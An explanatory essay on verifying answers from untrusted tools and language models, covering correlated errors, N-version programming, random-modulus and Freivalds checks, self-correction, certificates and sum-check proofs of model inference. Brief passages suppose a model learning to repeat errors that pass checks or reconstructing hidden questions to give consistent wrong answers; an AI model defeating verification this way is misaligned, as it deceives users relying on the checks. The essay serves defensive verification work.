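*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study language models that judge whether claims are true. If two tools are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' written verdicts, both are wrong 3.25% of the time. The rate at which both are wrong can never exceed the error rate of the better tool.

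In arithmetic, two tools can both be wrong and still disagree, because there are so many possible wrong answers. Suppose each tool is wrong 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same answer one time in ten. They then agree on a wrong answer 0.1% of the time and are both right 81% of the time, so only about 0.12% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.25, and they give the same answer six times in ten when both are wrong, the figure rises to about 2.3%. That is still lower than the 10% error rate of either tool alone, but almost twenty times the figure for independent errors.

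The user can sometimes cause the same error in both computations. If somebody misreads 4,837 on an invoice as 4,387 and types it into two calculators, both will give the same wrong product. A second person who copies the numbers from the invoice again would probably catch the error.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same faults

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. The computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. If each version failed rarely and independently, two would almost never fail together.

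Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to determine from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

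Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 tests on which two or more failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero. The students had not copied from each other, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities.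 Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which ones.

Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to AI coding agents instead of students. Their results support both points. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

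The agents wrote in three programming languages, but this made hardly any difference. *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports 426 tests on which at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. Across all the programs, there were only 429 tests on which at least two failed, so nearly all of these must have caused failures in at least two programs in every language. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

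Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a typical group would have failed less than once in a million tests.

Shared misunderstandings are less likely in arithmetic, because nobody has to interpret what 4,837 × 7,629 means. But two programs can still share a fault if they use the same multiplication library or run on the same processor.

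### How often language models share a mistake

A user who doubts one language model's answer may well ask another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

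Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to mark other models' answers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user cannot tell which one.

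Picking models with different origins may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a user may gain more by choosing an accurate second model than an unrelated one.

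None of these studies used long multiplication, where a wrong answer can be any of millions of numbers and two models should give the same one less often. But there is some reason to expect matching errors in addition, because two models that both make mistakes on close carries, as the model Wen and colleagues studied does, could easily produce the same wrong total. An ordinary calculator is a better second tool, because it works in a completely different way and costs almost nothing to use.

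### Asking the same tool in another form

Someone with only one tool can check an answer by asking the tool a related question. The answer to 4,837 × 7,629 should equal the answer to 7,629 × 4,837, and also the sum of 4,837 × 7,000 and 4,837 × 629. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester does not need to know any of the right answers, only how they should be related.

This works well against random slips, and it can also expose errors that depend on the wording of a question, like those that Sato found. But it misses a systematic error that affects both forms in the same way. For example, a tool might do long multiplication correctly except that it takes 7 × 9 to be 53. It would give 36,901,463 for 4,837 × 7,629, which is 10 too low. Reversing the order of the numbers would give the same result, and so would splitting 7,629 into 7,000 and 629, because the tool would still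 have to multiply 7 by 9 to work out 4,837 × 629. Splitting 7,629 into 7,624 and 5 removes the 9, so the total would be 36,901,473, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

The Pentium's division fault is another example. Doubling both numbers should not change the quotient, so a user might have checked 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 by computing 8,391,670 ÷ 6,291,454. But a computer stores such a number as a string of binary digits with a separate scale factor, and doubling changes only the scale factor. Coe notes that a number that triggered the fault would still trigger it when doubled, so the Pentium would have given the same wrong answer twice. Multiplying both numbers by 15 would have been a much better check, because it changes the digits. The software fix that Intel eventually recommended used this fact. According to Nicely, it checked for dangerous divisors and multiplied both numbers by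 15/16 before dividing, which always made the divisor's digit pattern harmless.

Some errors get past every test of a given kind. A calculator that made all its products 15% too big would pass any test that splits a factor, because the parts and the whole would be too big in the same proportion. For positive whole numbers, this is the only kind of error that always passes. Write *f*(*a*, *b*) for the tool's answer to *a* × *b*. If splitting *b* into ones never changes the total, then *f*(*a*, *b*) is *b* times *f*(*a*, 1). Splitting *a* in the same way gives

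*f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab* × *f*(1, 1).

A tool that passed every splitting test could be wrong only by a constant factor, and asking it for 1 × 1 would reveal the factor. But nobody can run every test, so a tool that is wrong on only a few pairs of numbers may pass all the tests a user tries.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often a related check misses language models' errors. They gave pairs of models two opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Accepting both shows that a model is wrong, even if nobody knows which claim is false, but a model that accepts only the false claim doesn't contradict itself. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, while the rest looked the same as agreement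 on the truth.

### Processors that fail without warning

The Pentium fault was in the design, so every chip had it, but a single chip can also have its own defect. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few processor cores (the separate calculating units on a chip) per several thousand machines that occasionally miscalculated without any error message. That year Facebook described a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, and some files went missing because their sizes came out as zero.

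Running a calculation again on the same core may not expose such an error, because some defective cores fail on the same numbers repeatedly, but running it on another machine very probably will. In the years after the Pentium affair, Nicely encountered more than fifty machine errors caused by faulty memory, disks and possibly operating systems. In several cases he had no reason to doubt the result until a second machine gave a different one. He recommended doing critical calculations twice, if possible on different processors with different software. Doing everything twice would be too expensive for companies with large data centres, so they also run test calculations with known answers on their machines and withdraw any core that fails.

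The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project, routinely double-checks its results. It looks for primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1, some of which have tens of millions of digits. Testing one candidate can take a computer days, and a single mistake usually makes the result wrong. The project has found that one or two in a hundred of its traditional tests gave wrong results even when the software had reported no serious problem.

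A second computer therefore repeated each test, and the project compared the last 64 binary digits of the two results. Two unrelated wrong results would match only about once in 18 billion billion times. To guard against software faults too, each run first shifted the digits of the starting number by a random amount. Because of the form of 2ᵖ − 1, multiplying by a power of two moves digits from one end of the number to the other, so the program can undo the shift at the end. Until then, the two runs work on different digits, so a fault that depends on particular digits is very unlikely to affect both in the same way.

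Doing every test twice doubles the work. Since 2020 the project has mostly used a different test, which also produces a proof that another computer can check in a small fraction of the time the test takes.

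## Random checks that cover a whole computation

Casting out nines and elevens never catches an error of 990, however often the user repeats the two checks. The user can fix this by choosing the modulus at random after the tool has answered. The user still compares remainders, but the check now has a good chance of catching any given error.

### A random modulus

To check 4,837 × 7,629, a user could pick one of the 143 three-digit primes at random, such as 103. Dividing 4,837 by 103 leaves a remainder of 99, and dividing 7,629 by 103 leaves 7. The product of 99 and 7 is 693, which leaves 75 when divided by 103. The correct answer, 36,901,473, also leaves 75, but the wrong answer 36,902,463 leaves 35 and fails the check.

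A wrong answer passes only if the chosen prime divides the error. If the answer has at most eight digits, the error is less than 100 million, and the product of any four different three-digit primes is larger than that. So at most three of the 143 primes can divide the error, and the check misses the error at most 2.1% of the time.

Larger primes catch wrong answers much more reliably. The product of two 100-digit numbers has at most 200 digits, and the user can reject any longer answer at once, so the error is below 10²⁰⁰. Multiplying 34 different primes above a million gives more than 10²⁰⁴, so at most 33 such primes can divide the error. If the user picks one of the 586,081 primes between one million and ten million at random, a wrong answer has less than a 1 in 17,000 chance of passing. A second prime, picked independently, reduces that chance to less than 1 in 300 million.

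The check takes far less work than the multiplication. To find a remainder, a computer goes through a number's digits from the left. At each digit it multiplies the remainder so far by 10, adds the digit, divides by the prime and keeps the new remainder. The two numbers and the answer have about 400 digits between them, so the check takes about 400 of these steps, while long multiplication would need 10,000 single-digit products. The check never calculates with a number of more than 14 digits. Few people would do all the steps by hand, but a short program on a cheap computer can do them. To find a prime, the program can draw random numbers between one million and ten million until it gets one, which takes about 15 draws on average.

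The figure of one in 17,000 is much more dependable than the one in nine for casting out nines because it depends on the user's random choice of prime, not on how the tool goes wrong. Even the worst possible error, a product of 33 of these primes, would pass only about once in 17,760 times. But the tool must answer before the user chooses the prime, because a tool given the prime 1,000,003 in advance could add 1,000,003 to the correct answer and pass.

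### Freivalds' algorithm

Language models and many other programs spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Hardware faults can corrupt these calculations without warning. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a training run of Meta's Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, in which silent errors caused six interruptions in 54 days. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a defective machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs.

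To multiply two matrices, a computer takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results to get one entry of the product. In [[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, the row (3, 4) and the column (6, 8) give the last entry, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the product has *n*² entries and each takes *n* multiplications, so the usual method needs *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000.

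In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check a matrix product. Suppose the tool reports that *A* × *B* = *C*, where all three are *n* × *n* matrices. The user picks a column *r* of random 0s and 1s, multiplies *B* by *r*, and multiplies *A* by the result. The user then multiplies *C* by *r* and compares the two columns. If *C* is correct, they always match, because *A*(*Br*) is the same as (*AB*)*r*. Multiplying a matrix by one column takes *n*² multiplications, so the check takes about 3*n*², or three million for *n* = 1,000.

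The correct answer in the small example is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the tool gives 51 instead of 50. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s expose the error.

| Random column *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

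At least half of the possible columns *r* expose a wrong answer, whatever the size of the matrices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in some row *i* and column *j*. The answer passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus an amount that depends only on the other entries of *r*. If those other entries are fixed, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry *i* by *d*, so at least one of the two choices makes it nonzero and exposes the error.

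One trial therefore misses a wrong answer at most half the time, and *k* independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty trials bring that probability below one in a million. For *n* = 1,000, they take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of multiplying the matrices again.

The user can get the same protection from a single trial by filling *r* with random whole numbers from 0 to 999,999. At most one value of *r*ⱼ can make the entry zero, so a wrong answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses a version of this check modulo a prime *p*, where the chance is at most 1/*p*.

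An older kind of check on matrix products works more like casting out nines. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) traces it to Huang and Abraham, who in 1984 proposed comparing sums of rows or columns. Comparing row sums amounts to using a column *r* of all 1s. It catches any single wrong entry but misses errors that cancel, such as when one entry is 5 too high and another in the same row is 5 too low. Repeating the check does not help, because *r* is the same every time.

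### Limits of the matrix check

Freivalds' proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually round decimals as they go. They round at different points when calculating *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, so the two columns may differ slightly even when the hardware is working properly. *Calibrating the Checksum* explains that any such check therefore needs a tolerance for these differences. The tolerance must be large enough to accept correct answers without letting real errors pass.

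One solution is to convert the decimals to whole numbers before the calculation. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes systems in which a protected part of a processor uses Freivalds' algorithm in this way to check matrix products from a faster but untrusted chip. One step in a language model produces decimals that do not fit this scheme, so the paper uses random numbers from a bell curve there and allows for small differences. It argues that this is acceptable because language models often tolerate small disturbances. Small errors may be harmless in a model's text, but a user who needs an exact total cannot assume they are.

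*Maverick* (2026) points out that the check also saves no computation when the tool multiplies a matrix by a single column, because the check requires a calculation of that size. This matters for language models, which do many such multiplications when they write text one token at a time.

A model uses the same matrices repeatedly, so the checker can do most of the work in advance. It multiplies a random row of numbers by the matrix once and keeps the result. Each later check takes only about 2*n* multiplications instead of *n*². *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* (Wasserman and Blum, 1997) proposed reusing random numbers like this in systems that have to respond quickly, and called it stored randomness.

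The checker must keep its stored random numbers secret for as long as it uses them. If a tool makes an error that passes the check, the same error in a later answer will also pass. A faulty chip might repeat the error by accident, and a tool that receives the results of the checks might learn to repeat it. Drawing new random numbers from time to time limits the damage.

The user must also have the matrices, and companies often keep the numbers inside their language models secret. A company can publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, to show that it has not changed the numbers. But *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor cannot multiply the sealed numbers by a random column. Most people who use a commercial model therefore cannot run this check.

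### Program checkers

In the 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks, which they set out in full in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). They called a procedure of this kind a program checker. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition. The checker takes a program, one input and a number *k*, and it may run the program on other inputs too. It has to meet two conditions:

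- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If a program is right on this input but wrong on others, the definition allows the checker to accept or reject. A rejection therefore shows that the program probably has a fault somewhere, but its answer on this input could still be correct.

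By this definition, another program known to be correct would count as a checker. Kompella and Adleman therefore add that a useful checker must be much faster than solving the problem, not counting the time the program takes to respond to the checker's queries. This requirement also forces the checker to work differently from the program, which makes it less likely to contain the same mistake.

A checker tests what happened on one input, so it covers the software, the operating system and the hardware together. A mathematical proof that a program is correct does not rule out errors caused by a defective chip. If somebody later writes a faster program for the same problem, the same checker will work for that too.

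Kompella and Adleman built a checker for modular exponentiation, which means raising a number *a* to a power *b* and keeping only the remainder after division by some *m*. RSA encryption depends on this calculation. Their checker uses the rule that

*a*ᵇ × *a*ᶠ = *a*ᵇ⁺ᶠ.

It picks *f* at random, runs the program to compute *a*ᶠ and *a*ᵇ⁺ᶠ, and tests whether the rule holds. This is metamorphic testing with randomly chosen inputs.

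A program that always returned 1 would satisfy the rule, so the checker first has to establish that the program is right on most inputs. It starts with powers small enough to calculate itself, then uses the program's answers on small powers to test those on larger ones.

The number of multiplications the checker needs grows extremely slowly with the size of *b*, so the checker is faster than any known way of doing the calculation for large enough numbers, but it may not be at practical sizes. If *b* has 2,048 binary digits, calculating the power directly takes about 3,000 multiplications. By a rough count, the published procedure takes more than 1,000 for each unit of *k*, so a checker with *k* = 10 would need over 10,000. Kompella and Adleman also describe a simpler checker for the RSA case, but its proof relies on a hypothesis they do not prove.

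### Correcting wrong answers

Rejecting a wrong answer still leaves the user without a right one. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found that for some problems, a user can get the right answer from a tool that always gets that particular question wrong. The tool only has to be right on most other questions. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method, which for multiplication uses the identity

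*xy* = (*x* − *r*)(*y* − *s*) + (*x* − *r*)*s* + *r*(*y* − *s*) + *rs*.

The user picks *r* and *s* at random, asks the tool for the four products on the right, and adds them up. All the arithmetic is modulo some number *N*, so only the remainder after division by *N* counts. If *N* is larger than the product, the remainder is the product itself.

Take 37 × 29 with *N* = 100, so that only the last two digits matter. The correct answer is 1,073, which becomes 73. Suppose the random numbers are *r* = 58 and *s* = 94. Then *x* − *r* is −21, which is the same as 79, and *y* − *s* is −65, which is the same as 35. The user asks for four products:

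| Question to the tool | Product | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 79 × 35 | 2,765 | 65 |
| 79 × 94 | 7,426 | 26 |
| 58 × 35 | 2,030 | 30 |
| 58 × 94 | 5,452 | 52 |

The last column adds up to 173, which again gives 73. The user never asked the tool for 37 × 29, so it would not have mattered if the tool always got that product wrong.

This works because each of the four questions, taken by itself, is a completely random pair of numbers. Subtracting a random *r* from 37 modulo 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 with equal probability. If the tool is wrong on a share *e* of all pairs, each of the four answers is wrong with probability *e*, so the total is wrong with probability at most 4*e*, even though the four questions are related to each other.

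The user can then repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer. If the tool is wrong on 1% of pairs, each round is wrong at most 4% of the time. The majority answer from five rounds, which take 20 questions, is wrong less than once in 1,600 times. Warmbrand's version allows the tool to be wrong on up to one pair in 16, so each round is right at least three-quarters of the time. It uses 12 ln(1/β) rounds to bring the risk of a wrong final answer down to β. Reducing that risk to one in a million takes 166 rounds, or 664 questions.

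This method cannot reliably correct a tool that is wrong too often. A tool that always computes 7 × 9 as 53 would get about 23% of products of numbers up to 9,999 wrong, so the bound of 4*e* on the chance of error in each round would be more than 90%.

The user therefore needs to know that the tool is right on most questions. A user who can verify answers in full could use a spot check. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a self-test for users who cannot, and it does not require knowing any right answers. It picks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y* at random and tests whether the tool's answers for *x*₁ × *y* and *x*₂ × *y* add up to its answer for (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × *y*.

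In modular arithmetic, a tool that always returned 0 would pass this test, so a second test checks that the answer for (*z* + 1) × *y* exceeds the answer for *z* × *y* by *y*, up to a multiple of *N*. The second test is unnecessary for ordinary whole numbers, because the procedure for them includes a correction that exposes a tool that always returns 0. Whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ gets too large, the procedure subtracts a fixed amount from the sum, then adds the missing part of the product back.

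Testing without any right answers takes many more questions. For ordinary multiplication, Warmbrand gives 1,152 ln(2/β) rounds of three questions each, or about 6,100 rounds when β = 1%. A tool that is wrong on more than one pair in 16 then fails at least 99% of the time, and one that is wrong on fewer than one in 864 passes at least 99% of the time. A user who could verify answers would need only 72 random ones, all correct, to be 99% confident that the error rate was below one in 16. But a computer can run 18,000 questions quickly, and the user only has to run the test once if the tool does not change.

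### Checkers inside processors

In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building checkers and correctors into processors to handle faults like the Pentium's. They specified some for multiplication and division that would work with any processor. The chip would monitor its own results and correct errors without interrupting the user, whether the errors came from the design or from a part that failed years later.

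For division, a simple corrector could work like Intel's software fix for the Pentium, except that it would multiply both numbers by a random factor instead of 15/16.

Blum and Wasserman's proposal would still be useful against defective cores like those that Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported at Google in 2021. But every extra check takes time or space on the chip, and most customers would see no difference.

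### What the user still has to trust

All these methods require that the tool have no access to the random numbers before it answers. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* ensures this by fixing the answer and the matrices before drawing the secret random columns. Someone checking a language model's arithmetic can do the same by saving the answer before picking a random prime. Asking the model to suggest the prime would undermine the check.

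Self-correction also requires the user to ask each question in a separate conversation, with no shared memory, because the proof assumes that the tool's answer to each question depends only on that question. A language model that sees both 79 and 58 in one conversation could add them, subtract 100 and recover the original 37. It could then give four answers that are consistent with each other but lead to a wrong total. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for keeping a question private, in which a weak device sends its random questions to two powerful devices that cannot communicate.

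The user also needs something trustworthy to draw the random numbers and do the remaining arithmetic. For a three-digit prime, dice and a pocket calculator are enough. Checking a product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a computer, but even a very slow one, doing a million multiplications a second, can run one trial of Freivalds' algorithm in about three seconds. The computer's speed matters less than whether it shares the tool's faults. Nicely's check on his reciprocals failed because of a shared fault.

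The checker can also contain mistakes. In *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004) used formal methods to examine several checkers in LEDA, a commercial library of programs for problems on networks and in geometry. They found a logical error in one for maximum flow, the most that can pass through a network of pipes or roads with limited capacity. LEDA's *Checking the Result of Maximum Flow Algorithms* describes its checking functions as "less complicated and less error prone" than the programs they check.

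LEDA's general point is still reasonable, since a short program has fewer places for mistakes and is easier to prove correct. But the figure of 2⁻ᵏ is guaranteed only if the program and its random number generator work correctly. If a faulty generator always returned 0, Freivalds' check would accept every answer, because any matrix multiplied by a column of zeros gives zeros.

Users can look for such faults by giving the checker answers they know to be wrong. Veit similarly recommends that every test of programs that run on AI chips come with a faulty program that passes basic checks. If the test cannot distinguish the faulty program from a good one, the test is too weak or badly specified.

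These checks exist only where somebody has found a suitable mathematical rule. According to *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008), researchers had designed checkers for specific functions from special algebraic or combinatorial properties of each one. Erata and colleagues write that for more than 40 years, experts had to find the identities needed for self-correction by hand.

Their system, Bitween, automates the search. It runs a program on related random inputs, looks for equations that connect the results, and tries to verify them. With a language model proposing which inputs to try, it found identities for 64 of 80 functions from science and machine learning. A version without the language model found identities for 43, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. All 80 were mathematical functions with structure to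 find, though, and nobody has a comparable identity for a legal opinion or a sales forecast.

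## Answers that come with evidence

If a tool returns a certificate along with its answer, the user can confirm the answer without trusting the tool. With a good certificate, a wrong answer cannot pass the check, whatever caused the error.

### One line that proves an answer

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. The tool returns 18, together with the equation

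18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198.

The user first divides both numbers by 18 and gets 14 and 11 with no remainder, so 18 is a common divisor. The user then checks the equation by confirming that 4 × 252 is 1,008, 5 × 198 is 990, and the difference is 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 1,008 and 990, and therefore their difference. No number larger than 18 divides 18, so 18 is the greatest common divisor.

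To confirm that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the user needs to check both that it divides the two numbers and that the tool's equation correctly writes it as a sum or difference of their multiples. The wrong answer 9 divides both numbers but has no such equation, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. The wrong answer 36 has an equation, 36 = 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but does not divide 198. No wrong answer can pass both parts, so the check has no false acceptances if the user does the arithmetic correctly. It can still raise a false alarm, since a tool may return 18 with a faulty equation.

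The usual way to find the 4 and the 5 is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 252 by 198 leaves 54, dividing 198 by 54 leaves 36, and dividing 54 by 36 leaves 18, which divides 36 exactly. Working backwards through these steps gives the equation. The user can check the equation without knowing the algorithm.

### The factors of RSA-896

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard, and RSA encryption depends on this. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Stephen Weis, who works at the AI company Anthropic, factored one of them on 19 September 2026 with the help of Claude, the company's language model. His post *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors.

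Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the processors were otherwise idle.

Checking the result takes one multiplication. Multiplying two 135-digit numbers involves 18,225 single-digit products, which would take the bookkeeper from the first section about 38 hours by hand and a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Anyone can start by checking the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

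People can check the factors without knowing how the tool found them. When Eric Lu published the factors of the previous record, the 260-digit RSA-260, he gave almost no details of his method. Scientific American reported only his remark, perhaps a joke, that he had used paper and pencil, but the factors were just as easy to verify.

Multiplying the factors does not show that they are prime, though. A tool could correctly report that 36,901,473 = 4,837 × 7,629, but this is not a prime factorisation, because 4,837 is 7 × 691 and 7,629 is 3 × 2,543. But computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, even one with hundreds of digits.

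### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm outputs a proof with every answer, and checking the proof must be simpler than running or understanding the algorithm. Without this requirement, any algorithm would qualify, because running it again would count as a check. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two integers, is certifying if it also outputs an equation expressing that divisor as a sum of integer multiples of the two. A certifying algorithm counts as efficient only if it and its checker together take at most a constant factor longer than the best known algorithm that gives no proof.

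An algorithm that gives evidence for its answers must do so for "no" as well as "yes". Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the algorithm returns a seating plan, which the host can compare with the list of quarrels. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns an odd number of guests in a ring, each of whom has quarrelled with both neighbours. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables would have to alternate around it, which can't work with an odd number of guests. The host can check either answer without knowing how the algorithm searched.

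A program checker has to work with a program that returns only answers, whereas the designer of a certifying algorithm changes the program to return proofs as well. A bug then usually shows up as a proof that fails. A wrong answer gets through only if the checker also has a fault that happens to hide the program's mistake.

Cook mentions certificates for optimisation, solving equations and showing that a number is prime. For many other calculations, nobody knows a short certificate. If a tool adds a trillion terms, for example, the obvious evidence is the list of terms, which is as long as the calculation.

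### Checking a sum by asking questions

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed letting the user question the tool. In an interactive proof, an untrusted tool (the prover) tries to convince a much weaker user or program (the verifier) that an answer is right. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a right answer. It is sound if no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a wrong one.

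Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published one of the most useful interactive proofs, the sum-check protocol, in 1990. It works on sums of the values of a polynomial. Take

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + *x* + 3*y* + 1,

where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The prover claims that the four values of *g* add up to 14. They are 1, 4, 2 and 7, so the claim is true, but the verifier wants to confirm it without working them all out.

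The prover first sums over *y* only, leaving *x* as an unknown, *X*. Since *g*(*X*, 0) is *X* + 1 and *g*(*X*, 1) is 3*X* + 4, the prover sends 4*X* + 5. The verifier then picks a random *X*, here 10, and asks about the remaining sum over *y*. The prover sends *g*(10, *Y*), which is 23*Y* + 11. Finally, the verifier picks a random *Y*, here 7, and calculates one value, *g*(10, 7), without the prover's help.

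| Prover sends | Verifier's test | Verifier's random choice | Value to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*X* + 5 | 5 (at 0) + 9 (at 1) = 14, as claimed | *X* = 10 | 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 |
| 23*Y* + 11 | 11 (at 0) + 34 (at 1) = 45 | *Y* = 7 | 23 × 7 + 11 = 172 |
| nothing | *g*(10, 7) = 140 + 10 + 21 + 1 = 172 | none | none |

Suppose the prover had claimed 15 instead. It could not send 4*X* + 5, which gives 14, but it might send 5*X* + 5, which gives 5 + 10 = 15 and passes the first test. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at *X* = 0, so at *X* = 10 the prover has to defend 55 when the true value is 45. It must then send another false line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 55, such as 23*Y* + 16. At *Y* = 7 this line gives 177, but the verifier calculates 172 and so rejects the claim.

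A lying prover therefore goes undetected only if one of the random choices falls where a false line crosses the true one. In practice, both sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, so each random choice comes from a finite field of *p* values. Each of the two rounds has at most one such crossing, so the chance of fooling the verifier is at most 2/*p*. With *p* = 1,000,003 this is about two in a million, and with *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1 it is less than one in a billion billion. The prime also has to be larger than any possible sum, or the prover could claim 14 + *p*, which equals 14 modulo *p*.

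Checking a sum of four terms this way takes more work than adding them up, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. A sum over 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion terms. If no variable appears squared or to a higher power, the verifier reads 40 short messages, calculates one value of *g* and has at most a 40/*p* chance of accepting a wrong total. The prover still has to compute the whole sum.

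As with the random primes in the previous section, the prover must not know the verifier's choices in advance. A prover that knew *X* would be 10 could claim a total of 33 and send 3*X* + 15. This expression passes the first test, because 15 + 18 = 33, and gives the true value of 45 at *X* = 10, so the prover could answer honestly for the rest of the conversation.

### Proving that a model ran correctly

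*Sable* (2026) uses the sum-check protocol to prove that somebody ran a language model exactly as specified. A single proof can need about 510,000 random choices. The prover generates these by feeding its messages into a hash function, whose outputs look random, so the verifier can check the finished proof later without asking the prover questions.

The proof relies on a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but it does not check that they lie in the range the theorems assume. If the weights are secret, the commitment comes from the company that the user has reason to distrust. A separate proof for each new model would close this gap, but the researchers have not built one. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover every weight. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

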